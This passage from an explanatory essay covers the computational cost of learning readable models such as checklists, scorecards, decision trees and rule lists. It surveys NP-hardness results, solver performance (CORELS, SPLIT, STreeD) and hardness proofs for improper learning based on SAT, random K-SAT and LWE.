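To turn this into loan decisions, we define one fact per item and n further facts as padding, each of which an applicant may have or lack. The bank approves an applicant who has only the padding facts, all n of them, and rejects anyone who has no item facts and lacks exactly one padding fact. With weights of 0 and 1, these decisions are possible only if every padding fact counts and the threshold is n. The bank also approves an applicant who has the main group's facts and n − B padding facts, which requires at least B of the main group's facts to count. For each of the other groups, the bank rejects an applicant who has that group's facts and n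 − b − 1 padding facts, so at most b of the group's facts can count. The items whose facts count in a scorecard that fits these decisions therefore solve the selection problem.

If the weights can be any numbers, the problem becomes easy. Each past decision gives an inequality, such as "the weights for having a job and owning a home must add up to at least the threshold". Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, finds suitable weights in polynomial time. Restricting the weights to 0 and 1 makes the problem hard because the learner can no longer adjust a weight gradually. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a problem can be hard for proper learners and easy for others.

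### Choosing a readable form that is easier to learn

The same data can therefore be easy or hard to learn from, depending on the exact form and size of the answer. As Pitt and Valiant put it, "Often a change of representation can make a difficult learning task easy". Before accepting that a legibility requirement will make learning much harder, it is worth checking whether a slightly wider form would satisfy the same readers.

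It may well do so in these examples. A person can read a short list of requirements about as easily as a set of checklists. The list also makes a rejection easier to explain, because the bank can name one requirement the applicant failed, whereas with three checklists it has to name a failed condition in each. Checklists are better for explaining an approval, since passing one is enough. A scorecard with weights like 0.8 and 1.3 takes more arithmetic than counting to five, but an applicant with a calculator can still check the decision.

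The loan decisions in the colouring proof have an even simpler description. Every approved applicant lacks one fact and every rejected applicant lacks two, so the rule "approve anyone who lacks at most one fact" fits the decisions for any graph. This one-sentence rule shows that an improper learner's answer can be legible, but a regulator who insisted on three checklists would exclude it and leave the learner with an NP-hard search.

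Not every wider form helps, though. Using harder data, Ghoshal and Saket proved that it is NP-hard to learn a two-checklist rule noticeably better than chance if the answer must be some combination of a fixed number of scorecards. A single scorecard is enough if it can also give weights to pairs of facts, but 100 facts make 4,950 pairs, and few people would want to read a scorecard that long.

Length can also be a problem for requirements. On the ten decisions from the graph with four vertices, the striking-out method starts with 64 candidate clauses and keeps 22. Sixteen of these are redundant, because each contains one of the six pairs listed above, and a simple program can delete them. But long lists are not always so easy to shorten. Pitt and Valiant cite proofs that it is NP-hard to find the shortest single OR of conditions that fits a set of data. Swapping approvals and rejections shows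 that finding the shortest single checklist is also NP-hard, even though finding some checklist that fits is easy.

So requiring the shortest possible answer can make even the simplest form hard to learn. If the developer can instead use any of several readable forms, with a length limit based on how much people can read, there are more chances to avoid the hard search. The developer can run the fast method for each form and check whether any of the answers is short enough.

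## Estimating the cost of small decision trees and rule lists

Suppose a bank records n yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant and decides whether to lend using a decision tree with s leaves, where each leaf is the decision at the end of a path. An outsider trying to recover the rule can require a tree with at most s leaves or accept a larger one. The best known methods for these two tasks have very different running times.

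### Finding the smallest tree, or any tree

Each path in a tree is a checklist, because every answer along it either requires a fact or forbids it. To find the smallest tree, a program can go through every checklist from longest to shortest and record in a table the smallest tree that correctly sorts the past applicants who pass it. For each checklist, the program tries every remaining fact as the next question and looks up the trees already recorded for the two longer checklists this creates. The entry for the empty checklist is the smallest tree for all the past applicants. With twenty facts, the table has 3.5 billion entries. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, put the running time of this approach at 2^O(n), where n is the number of facts, and know of nothing faster for a learner that must return the smallest tree.

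In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler found a much faster method for a learner that may return a larger tree. In any tree with s leaves, one of the two branches below the first question has at most s/2 leaves. The learner therefore tries each fact as the first question and, for each answer, runs itself with a budget of s/2 on the applicants who gave that answer. As soon as one run succeeds, the learner keeps that branch and runs itself on the remaining applicants with the full budget s. It never has to undo this choice, because a tree that fits all the applicants also fits any subset of them. Each halving of the budget multiplies the work by at most about 2n², and there are log₂ s halvings, so the total is n^O(log s).

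The tree it returns can also have n^O(log s) leaves, because one branch gets the full budget again at every question. If the bank's tree has 8 leaves and there are 20 facts, the returned tree can have up to 1,351 leaves. With 16 leaves and 100 facts, the limit is about four million, which is too many for anyone to read.

There is good evidence that no method does much better in general. In *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) prove that finding an accurate tree, even one of unlimited size, takes more than polynomial time if randomised algorithms need exponential time for SAT. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of yes-or-no variables makes a logical formula true. Under a further conjecture, the time needed is n^Ω(log s), which matches Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method. Both results hold even if the learner may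 answer with an OR of any number of checklists.

### Converting a trained model into a small tree

A developer who already has an accurate but unreadable model can also query it by asking about invented applicants. For decades it was unclear whether queries made it easy to find the smallest tree. The fast method mentioned earlier, for populations in which every combination of facts is equally likely, suggested that they might. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) showed in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that queries do not make this easy for arbitrary populations.

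The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge in a graph. It is NP-hard to tell graphs with a cover of k vertices from graphs in which every cover is larger by some small fixed percentage. In the proof, each of the graph's n vertices stands for a fact about an applicant, and a model approves an applicant only if exactly two of these facts are true and an edge joins their vertices.

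Any tree that matches this model has a path on which every answer is no. An applicant with no true facts follows that path, and the model rejects them. If the path left out both ends of some edge, an applicant with exactly those two facts would also follow it and be rejected, although the model approves them. The facts on the path therefore form a vertex cover. The tree also needs at least one more question for each of the m edges, because after a yes about one end, it can't classify the applicant without an answer about the other. So if every cover has at least k′ vertices, every matching tree has at least k′ + m questions. Conversely, a cover of k vertices gives a tree with at most k + m + mn questions, where the last term counts the questions needed to check that all the other facts are false.

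The mn term can be much larger than the difference between k and k′. For example, suppose the smallest cover of a graph with 100 vertices and 150 edges has either 60 vertices or at least 66. In the first case some tree has at most 15,210 questions, and in the second every tree has at least 216, so the size of the smallest tree may not be enough to determine which case holds. Koch and colleagues fix this by adding ℓ extra copies of the facts to the model, which multiplies every term except mn by ℓ + 1. With ℓ = 2,500, some tree has at most 540,210 questions in the first case and every tree has at least 540,216 in the second, so a learner that always found the smallest tree would distinguish the two cases.

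Queries don't help because anyone can compute this model's decisions from the list of edges, without knowing the smallest cover. A program for solving vertex cover could therefore answer all the learner's queries itself, so a fast query learner would give a fast method for vertex cover. The full proof also chooses a population concentrated on a few revealing applicants, so that even a tree that makes some mistakes must be large.

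A difference of six questions in half a million rules out only learners that return the smallest tree or one extremely close to it. The 2024 paper widens the gap by combining r copies of the problem, each with its own facts, into a model that approves an applicant if an odd number of the copies would, an operation called XOR. We can build a tree for the combined model by attaching a tree for the second copy to every leaf of a tree for the first, and so on. If each copy's tree has s leaves, the combined tree has s^r. Koch and colleagues prove that no other construction gives a substantially smaller tree, even if the tree may make a small share of mistakes. If one copy's tree must be 1% larger in the second case than in the first, then the combined tree for 70 copies must be about twice as large.

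So unless NP = RP, no fast learner can always return a tree within a fixed factor of the smallest, whether the factor is 2 or 1,000. The error tolerance in the theorem shrinks as the factor grows. The 2023 result holds even when the learner receives a full description of the model and the population, and even when the model is itself a decision tree. A bank with a sprawling tree therefore has no guaranteed fast way to trim it to the smallest equivalent.

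### How solvers prune the search

Programs nevertheless find the best small tree or rule list for many real datasets. They use a method called branch and bound, which often takes only a few calculations to rule out a large group of candidates without examining each one.

CORELS, the rule-list solver in Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues' *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), scores each list by adding its error rate on the training data to a penalty λ for every rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose the best list so far has two rules and misclassifies 10% of applicants, for a score of 0.12. The solver then considers three opening rules that already misclassify 9.5% of all applicants. Later rules can't change those decisions, so every list that starts this way scores at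 least 0.095 + 0.03 = 0.125, and the solver can discard them all. With 122 candidate conditions, that removes 14,042 five-rule lists in one step.

CORELS uses two more shortcuts. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they catch the same applicants, so the solver keeps only the more accurate one. If applicants with identical facts had different outcomes, any list must get some of them wrong, which raises the lowest score a partial list could still reach.

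Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, predicting who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They estimated that checking every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS took about 36 seconds. Without the shortcut for identical applicants, it ran for more than two hours and used about 250 gigabytes of memory before they stopped it. They estimated that the 36-second search would have taken 13.5 days on a computer from 1984.

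The guarantee covers only lists made from conditions that another program generated in advance. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that build the rules during the search and minimise the total number of conditions. That number may be a better measure of how long a list takes to read.

GOSDT, a solver for decision trees from the same research community, applies similar reasoning to each possible question. Suppose the best tree starting with "owns a home" scores at least 0.14, while the best starting with "missed a payment" scores at most 0.13. The solver can drop "owns a home" without computing either score exactly. It also stores its results, because two paths with the same answers in a different order lead to the same applicants. The saving is large. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory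 to PRAXIS*, cite a count of about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4 on twenty facts, where depth is the largest number of questions on any path. But Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, note that an exact solver has to solve on the order of (2n)^d separate subproblems for n facts and depth d, which is about 2.6 million for these trees.

Much of the recent progress comes from giving up the guarantee of finding the best tree where it matters little. The traditional greedy method, CART, chooses each question by how well it immediately separates the outcomes and never revises that choice. It can miss a good pair of questions when neither is useful alone, for example if the bank approves applicants for whom exactly one of two facts is true. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree, so their program,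 SPLIT, searches thoroughly there and chooses greedily further down. On a dataset about bicycle rentals, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds and SPLIT around 10. A variant called LicketySPLIT took about one second. It runs in polynomial time, which doesn't contradict the NP-hardness results because it isn't guaranteed to return the best tree.

Sampling can also reduce the computation needed to learn rule lists. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) trains on random samples orders of magnitude smaller than the full dataset, and its lists come very close to the CORELS optimum. This fits the sample-size formula, which doesn't depend on how many records the bank holds.

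### Search time on larger datasets

Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, ran an exact solver called STreeD on five datasets, including two about consumer credit, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. The datasets had 10,459 to 786,363 records and, after conversion to yes-or-no form, 230 to 758 facts. They compared STreeD's results with those of their own heuristic, which selects twenty promising facts, merges records that have become identical, solves the smaller problem exactly, and then tries other facts.

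| Depth limit | Median time, exact search | Median time, heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 607 seconds, with many runs cut off | 18 seconds |
| 5 | No tree within the limits | 42 seconds |
| 6 | No tree within the limits | 95 seconds |
| 7 | No tree within the limits | 224 seconds |

The heuristic lost very little accuracy compared with the exact solver. In 60 of the 75 comparisons at depths 2 to 4, its training accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the solver's, and its average test accuracy was slightly higher. Deeper trees were also of limited use. Test accuracy peaked at depth 3 on two datasets, depth 4 on two others and depth 5 on the fifth.

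Exact search is faster when there are fewer facts. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) timed STreeD on artificial data with 100,000 records. It found the best tree of depth 4 in seconds with 50 facts, but needed more than two hours with 300. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) warns that if a time limit interrupts an exact solver of this type, the unfinished tree can be worse than a greedy one.

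How a developer limits a tree's size also affects the search. Babbar and colleagues cite a study in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to interpret and, for a given number of leaves, preferred deep trees to shallow ones. But exact solvers' running time rises steeply with depth, so a depth limit chosen to make the search finish may exclude some of the most readable trees.

### How much accuracy a small model gives up

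The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a co-author of CORELS and SPLIT, has made the best-known argument that readable models need not be less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she urges developers to build interpretable models from the start, because explanations added to an opaque model can perpetuate bad practice. Part of her case is the empirical claim that simple models often predict as well as complex ones on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

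On the Broward County data, CORELS produced a list of three or four rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences. The list was right about 66.5% of the time on people outside its training data. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that relies on more than 130 questions, was right 66.0% of the time. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees into a predictor that is hard to read, did not do significantly better. On a second dataset, about police searches for weapons in New York, boosted trees found more of the weapons than CORELS but also raised more false alarms.

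Two datasets are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the comparison was not very demanding. Angelino and colleagues ran the complex models with default settings on data already reduced to yes-or-no facts, which may have removed detail those models could have used. Reoffending is also hard to predict from the available records. Every method got a third of the cases wrong, so their equal scores may reflect the limits of the data more than the merits of the methods.

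Larger studies have mostly compared trees with other trees, so they measure how much better search helps but not how much accuracy is lost by requiring a tree. Across 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found that the best trees of depth 3, 4 and 5 were more accurate on new data than greedy trees of the same depth, by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. Greedy trees with no depth limit matched the best trees' accuracy but were about five times larger. For a bank that needs readable rules, the main benefit of better search is therefore a smaller tree. This difference in size resembles the theoretical difference between strictly and weakly proper learners, although a factor of five is far smaller than n^O(log s).

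Some researchers doubt that better search helps much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods often turn out to be optimal or close to it once somebody computes the optimum. This is compatible with an average gap of one or two points, which can come from a minority of datasets. Babbar and colleagues mention some datasets with gaps of up to ten points.

Rudin's claim is weakest where a few rules can't capture the true pattern. On two large datasets, one on forest types and one from particle physics, van der Linden and colleagues found that unrestricted greedy trees became steadily more accurate with more data, growing to as many as tens of thousands of nodes. Trees of depth 3 could not keep improving, however well the solver searched. Artificial data in which the outcome depended on a weighted sum of measurements gave a similar result, because a tree needs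 many splits to approximate a sloping line. A scorecard would express such a rule briefly, so the problem may be specific to trees rather than common to all readable models. Neither trees nor scorecards are promising for photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means little. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* confines its argument to high-stakes decisions.

### What a hardness theorem predicts about one dataset

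These solvers work on problems that are considered intractable in theory. Angelino and colleagues describe the exponential number of rule lists as "a worst case bound that is not realized in practical settings". The theorems are about the worst case, so they are consistent with the solvers' run times on practical problems.

The theorems guarantee only that each fast method fails on some inputs, and the cases in the proofs are very unusual. In the vertex-cover construction, changing any one fact about an approved applicant gets them rejected, and the data has no pattern beyond an arbitrary list of edges. In ordinary credit data, a few facts such as missed payments carry much of the information, so a solver finds a good tree early and can use its score to discard most other trees.

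The proofs also concern trees whose size grows with the number of facts. If the depth is fixed at 4, then (2n)^4 is a polynomial and NP-hardness doesn't apply. Trees that people can read are small, so the theorems mostly don't cover them. The search can still take a long time at a fixed depth. With 758 facts, (2n)^4 is about five trillion, and each further level could multiply the work by around 1,500. In Tu and Fan's experiments, the median time rose 14-fold from depth 2 to depth 3 and at least sixfold from depth 3 to depth 4, where the time limit hid the full increase. Pruning removed most of the worst-case growth but left enough to stop the exact solver at depth 5.

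From these theorems, a developer can expect that a solver that takes a minute may take days after a modest increase in the size limit, and that no solver will be fast on every dataset. The developer can't use them to predict how long the search will take on a particular dataset, or how accurate the best small tree will be. Good trees can also be very rare. Heile and colleagues report an estimate that even a generous set of near-optimal trees, allowing five percentage points of extra error, makes up about 10^−37 percent of all the trees in the class. Drawing trees at random would almost certainly not find one, yet their program recovers nearly the whole set on many datasets.

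Much of the search time goes into proving that nothing better exists. For the New York data with λ = 0.01, CORELS found the best list in about eight thousandths of a second and spent the next 70 seconds confirming it. With λ = 0.0025, which allowed lists of six to ten rules, it took about a minute to find the best list and 27 minutes in total. A bank that only wants a good rule can stop the search early. The proof matters more when someone claims that no readable model is accurate enough, because it establishes the best training score that any permitted model of that kind can achieve.

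### A check to run before setting a size limit

Since theory can't give the cost for a particular dataset, a developer has to measure it. The experiment needs only ordinary tools:

1. Set aside test data that no method uses for training. Repeat the whole comparison on about five different splits.
2. Train a boosted ensemble or another unrestricted model, and tune it properly. A weak rival would make the readable model look better than it is.
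3. Choose several size limits, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32 leaves, and ask the intended readers which of the resulting trees they can follow.
4. At each limit, fit a greedy tree, a near-optimal tree from a program such as SPLIT, and an exact tree with a fixed time allowance. Do the same for rule lists.
5. Record test accuracy, actual size, the time taken to find the best model, and the time taken to prove it optimal if the solver finishes.

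Readable models need tuning as well. Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees overfit small datasets when nobody tunes their size, which had led earlier researchers to think thorough search was harmful. They recommend choosing the size by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the training data and testing on the rest. They also advise optimising accuracy directly if accuracy is the goal.

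Suppose the ensemble is right on 86% of new applicants, and the best trees found with 4, 8 and 16 leaves are right on 81%, 84% and 85%. The solver proves that no tree of the same size fits the training data better than the first two, but runs out of time on the third. If readers can manage at most eight leaves, requiring a tree lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Searching longer for an eight-leaf tree with a better fit would be pointless, but the developer could try a rule list or a scorecard instead. At 16 leaves, the remaining one-point gap might come from the tree form or from the unfinished search, and only a longer run can determine which.

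Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes a lot of test data. With 2,000 test applicants, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference on a single train-test split could easily be due to chance.

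## Checking whether a learner free to use any form would do better

A search for a small tree may run for days because the data is hard to learn from whatever form the answer takes, in which case the bank would gain nothing by dropping the legibility requirement. For the bank with three checklists, we know that the legibility requirement causes the difficulty, because a fast learner exists once the answer is allowed to be a list of requirements. To find the cause for other rules, we need either a fast unrestricted learner or a proof that none exists. Such proofs are much harder to find than proofs about proper learners.

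### Why the usual proof fails

The 3-colouring proof works because a proper learner's output belongs to the class, so a good fit to the data shows that a suitable rule exists. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) explains why this step fails when the learner may use any form.

An improper learner can fit the data well even when no rule in the class does. For example, no three checklists fit the ten decisions built from the four-vertex graph, but six requirements fit them perfectly. So we can't tell from the improper learner's good fit whether the graph has a 3-colouring.

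In *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008), Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave evidence that standard techniques can't repair this argument. They asked whether P ≠ NP implies that some efficiently computable rules are hard to learn in any form. The most direct proof would convert each instance of an NP-hard problem into a source of labelled examples that follow an efficient rule exactly when the instance's answer is yes. As far as they knew, every earlier NP-hardness proof for learning had worked this way. They showed that a proof of this kind for improper learning would imply that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes above NP, collapses, which most researchers believe is false.

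Their argument starts from the fact that such a proof needs an efficient program to generate its examples. The program turns random digits into an applicant and a decision. Someone who could run it backwards could take a new applicant, find digits that produce that applicant, run the program forwards on those digits and read off the decision. This would predict decisions accurately without any learning, so the examples can be hard to predict only if the program is hard to reverse. Cryptographers call a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse a one-way function, and nobody knows how to prove from P ≠ NP that one exists.

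Applebaum and colleagues also considered proofs that query the learner in a fixed number of rounds. Such a proof would give a way to turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough in cryptography. They could not rule out proofs with unlimited rounds.

### Using data with no pattern

If one-way functions exist, no fast learner, even one free to use any form, can recover every efficient multi-step computation from its answers alone. But that class is very large and includes unreadable computations, so researchers needed other methods for simpler classes, such as combinations of checklists.

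Daniely and colleagues found one that uses random data. Suppose 500,000 applicants have 100 facts each, and the bank decides every case by tossing a coin. A learner receives 500 of these cases and uses no randomness of its own. The cases and their decisions fit into 50,500 bits, so the learner can return at most 2^50,500 different predictors. Any one predictor has a chance of at most 2^−62,500 of getting three quarters of the 500,000 decisions right. The chance that any of the predictors the learner could return does so is therefore at most 2^−12,000, whatever form they take.

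We could therefore use a fast learner to distinguish decisions that follow a rule in the class from decisions with no pattern, by running it and checking whether its answer fits. To prove that the class is hard to learn in every form, we only need to find patternless decisions that no fast method can distinguish from decisions that follow such a rule.

One source of such data is the random K-SAT problem. Many conditions are drawn at random, each an OR of K yes-or-no variables or their opposites. The problem is to decide whether the set is satisfiable, meaning that some setting of the variables makes every condition true. With enough conditions the set is almost certainly not satisfiable, but proving this for a particular set seems to be hard. We can treat each condition as an applicant and an unknown setting of the variables as the bank's rule, so that the bank approves the conditions its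 setting makes true. Telling satisfiable sets from random ones is then like telling decisions that follow a rule from decisions that don't.

The 2014 paper assumed that a very broad family of random problems like this is hard. *How to refute a random CSP* (Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, 2015) showed that this was false, even in the three cases the paper had used. Daniely had already recognised the assumption as the weak point, and calls it "rather speculative" in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). By then, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had rebuilt the main result on random K-SAT alone, in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014). Their new assumption is that as K grows, the number of conditions needed for a fast proof of unsatisfiability grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. The best methods they knew of need roughly n^5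 conditions when K is 10, so the assumption could still hold even if considerably better algorithms were found.

Under this assumption, no fast learner of any form can do noticeably better than a coin flip on rules made of q checklists if q grows faster than log n, where n is the number of facts. Later work extended this result to any number of checklists that grows with n, however slowly, under an assumption about pseudorandom generators. With a fixed number of checklists, the improper method from the 1980s remains fast. Requiring the learner to output checklists therefore causes the difficulty when the bank uses three of them, but not when the number keeps growing with n.

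Servedio notes that proving a problem hard for learners free to use any form requires stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, because the proofs need problems that are hard on average. One such assumption held up for about a year. Developers therefore have less reason to rely on a claim that a problem is hard in every form than on a claim that it is hard for proper learners.

### When the shortage is of examples

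Blanc and colleagues derived a result about improper learners from NP-hardness by limiting the number of examples as well as the running time. They built a class of rules from SAT, the satisfiability problem for logical formulas.

Each rule in the class has its own secret formula. An input consists of a formula and a position number. The rule outputs 0 if the input's formula is not the secret one, or if the secret formula has no solution. Otherwise, it takes the formula's first solution in alphabetical order, encodes it with an error-correcting code, and outputs the digit at the given position. The code allows the solution to be recovered even if a small share of the digits are wrong.

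The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. It largely determines how many examples a learner needs when computing time is unlimited. Here it is 1, the lowest value for any class with more than one rule, because no two inputs can receive all four combinations of labels. If the two inputs contain different formulas, no rule can output 1 for both. If they contain the same formula, every rule either labels both 0 or gives them the two digits fixed by that formula's solution.

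For a formula with 100 variables, a slow learner can work from a handful of examples. An input labelled 1 reveals the secret formula, and the learner can then try up to 2^100 settings, about 10^30, to find the solution. A fast learner has to collect the digits of the encoded solution from the examples, which only requires recording them. If the solution has 300 digits and each example shows one at random, 900 examples reveal about 95% of them.

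Blanc and colleagues prove that there is no good compromise in between. Suppose a fast learner needed only m examples. Given any formula, we could make up m examples about it, guess their labels, and run the learner. If we guessed correctly, its output would be right for most positions, and the code would let us recover the whole solution, which we could then check. To try every set of guesses, we would run the learner 2^m times. With 20 examples, that is about a million runs, which would give us a fast method for SAT, but with 100 examples it is no better than trying every solution. The proof avoids the barrier of Applebaum and colleagues because it works only against learners that use few examples.

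If randomised algorithms need exponential time for SAT, a learner with fewer than some small constant times n examples needs exponential time, while a somewhat larger constant times n is enough for a fast learner. Both statements hold for learners of any form. Yet every rule in the class can be written as a fairly small decision tree, which checks the formula digit by digit and then looks up the answer for the position. A bank with too few examples would not benefit from using a neural network instead of the tree, but it would benefit from collecting more examples. Developers who compare a readable model with an unrestricted one should therefore vary the amount of data as well as the form.

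### Decision trees and learning with errors

In November 2026, Vardi's *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* gave the first proof, under a widely used assumption, that small decision trees are hard to learn even when the learner can use any form of hypothesis. Its lower bound on running time is close to the running time of the best known algorithm.

LWE stands for "learning with errors". Someone chooses a secret list of n whole numbers smaller than q and publishes a series of equations about them. For each equation, they pick random multipliers, compute the weighted sum of the secret numbers, add a small random error and keep the remainder after dividing by q. If the secret numbers are 3 and 7, q is 16 and the multipliers are 2 and 5, the weighted sum is 41 and the remainder is 9. With an error of +1, they publish 2, 5 and 10. Anyone could recover the secret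 by ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but no known fast method can even distinguish the published numbers from random ones when the errors are included. Much of modern cryptography depends on this.

Vardi's strongest results assume that distinguishing them takes exponential time, or more precisely that no algorithm does it in 2^o(n) steps. The proof uses an encryption scheme that Oded Regev based on LWE:

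1. The published equations serve as a public key. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the sender adds up a random selection of them, and adds a further q/2 or so if the digit is 1.
2. Someone who knows the secret numbers can subtract their contribution. What remains is close to 0 if the digit was 0 and close to q/2 if it was 1.
3. Anyone can encrypt random digits with the public key, and so produce any number of labelled examples. The encrypted message plays the part of the applicant, and the digit is the decision.
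4. A learner that predicted the digits in new messages would break the encryption. It wouldn't matter whether its predictor was a tree, a neural network or anything else.

Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov had already used this approach for other classes. It doesn't apply directly to small trees, because decryption uses every number in the message. Vardi therefore divides the secret numbers into blocks and replaces the message with a set of tables, one per block. Each table lists the block's contribution to the sum for every value the block might have. Decryption reads one entry from each table, chosen by the actual secret, plus one further number. With six secret numbers and q equal to 36, blocks of two give three tables of 1,296 entries each, so decryption reads four numbers, while blocks of three give two tables of 46,656 entries each, so it reads only three.

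Longer blocks thus make each example larger but let the rule depend on less of it. A rule that depends on only κ yes-or-no facts fits into a tree with at most 2^κ leaves, since the tree can ask about each of them in turn. By choosing the length of the blocks, Vardi proves that no learner of any form can learn trees with at most N leaves over N facts in time

N^o(log N/(log log N)²).

The logarithms here are base 2. The limit applies even to learners that do only slightly better than guessing. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm takes N^O(log N) time on the same problem, so the two exponents differ by a factor of about (log log N)². To exclude only polynomial-time learners, a considerably weaker form of the LWE assumption is enough.

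Together, these results suggest that requiring a learner to output a tree adds little to the running time if the tree can be any size, though Vardi does not draw this conclusion. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm always outputs a tree, and under the LWE assumption no learner of any form can be very much faster in the worst case. Keeping the tree small enough for a person to read adds much more time. With 100 facts and constants ignored, the best known search for the smallest tree takes about 2^100, or 10^30, steps, while Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's method takes about 10^13.

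This inference is limited because a factor of (log log N)² in the exponent could still allow a large difference in time. The theorem describes growth and gives no useful bound for ordinary datasets. With 1,024 facts, log N is 10 and (log log N)² is about 11, so the exponent in the formula is below 1. Vardi also leaves open whether trees are hard to learn when the number of leaves is at most a fixed power of log N, a range that includes nearly all the trees that people can read.

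### When some of the data is wrong

An improper learner can also be more accurate, even if both learners have unlimited time and data. Guy Blanc, who co-wrote the SAT-based result, studies this in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026). An adversary corrupts a fraction η of the data, and the learner may return a randomised predictor, such as one that approves a certain kind of applicant 70% of the time. A proper learner may choose at random only among rules in the class.

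Blanc shows that proper learners cannot achieve the best possible error, using a class in which each rule approves exactly one kind of applicant. Suppose the bank has ten equally common kinds of applicant and approves only one of them. A clerk records every approval as a rejection, which corrupts 10% of the data. The outsider sees only rejections and cannot tell which kind the bank approves.

The sensible answer is to reject everyone, which is wrong for one kind in ten. This rule isn't in the class, so a proper learner has to pick a kind to approve. If it picks the wrong one, it errs on two kinds, the one it approves and the one it should have approved. However it chooses, there is some kind that it picks at most a tenth of the time. If that is the kind the bank approves, the learner's average error is at least 0.9 × 20%, or 18%. In general, the proper learner's error is at least 2η(1 − η),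 while an improper learner's error can get arbitrarily close to η.

A proper learner also does worse if the adversary can insert invented applicants. Suppose no real applicants are of the kind the bank approves, and the other nine kinds are equally common. The adversary replaces 10% of the records with false rejections of the missing kind. The data then look exactly as they did before, so a proper learner again has to guess. When it guesses wrong, it misclassifies one of the nine kinds that do apply, so its average error is at least 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%. Blanc's improper learner guarantees an error of about ½ · η/(1 − η) for any class of finite VC dimension, which is 5.6% at η = 10%.

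These gaps are a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost by requiring legibility. "Reject everyone" is easier to read than any rule in the class, so the proper learner does worse only because the list of permitted rules is narrow, and a regulator could add the missing one. Blanc's general method is less readable. To handle invented applicants, it chooses at random among committees of up to seven rules, and each committee decides by majority vote. A bank might also have to treat identical applicants alike, which rules out random decisions. In the worst case, proper learners then achieve the lowest possible error, so improper learning has no advantage. The advantage can remain if no single kind of applicant is common, because the bank can make the random choice once for each kind and keep the result, but the outcome would be hard to explain to an applicant.

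In the most extreme case, no proper learner exists. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) studies learners that predict an endless series of labels and must eventually stop making mistakes. It constructs a class of rules for which some computer program succeeds, but no program can succeed if its predictors must always remain consistent with the class, however much computing time it has. The class contains infinitely many rules, however, so this cannot happen with a finite set of checklists or small trees.

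### When the learner can ask questions

Improper learning has no such advantage in a setting that resembles converting a trained model into a readable one. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) considers a learner that can invent inputs and ask for their correct labels, which can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs. For instance, a learner can find a cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 to within 0.01 by asking seven questions, each of which halves the remaining range. With random examples, it would need on the order of hundreds.

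For some classes, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions, as it does for the cut-off. Wang and Dughmi show that if an improper learner achieves this, a proper learner can too. They draw a random set of inputs large enough that any two rules in the class that agree on the whole set also agree on nearly all of the population. An improper learner with such a low error must label every input in the set correctly. The true rule belongs to the class, so at least one rule in the class gives the same labels. A proper learner can output such a rule and be almost as accurate, without asking more questions.

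The argument requires correct labels and a class of finite VC dimension that contains the true rule. It applies to the number of questions, not to computing time. Finding a rule in the class that matches the labels is the same fitting problem that is NP-hard for three checklists. So a developer who can question a trained model may need no extra questions to get a readable answer, but computing that answer may still take a long time.

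### Deciding what to blame

A developer can test whether the legibility requirement is hurting accuracy on a particular dataset by training a well-tuned unrestricted model on the same examples. If that model also fails, the requirement is probably not the main problem, though a better unrestricted method might still exist. If it succeeds, either no small readable rule is accurate enough or the search missed one that is. An exact solver can determine which is true if it finishes.

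Measured by running time, a problem can be easy for both a learner restricted to one form and an unrestricted learner, hard for both, or hard only for the restricted learner. It can't be hard only for the unrestricted learner, because that learner could use the same method as the restricted one.

| Case | Examples | Effect of dropping the required form | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
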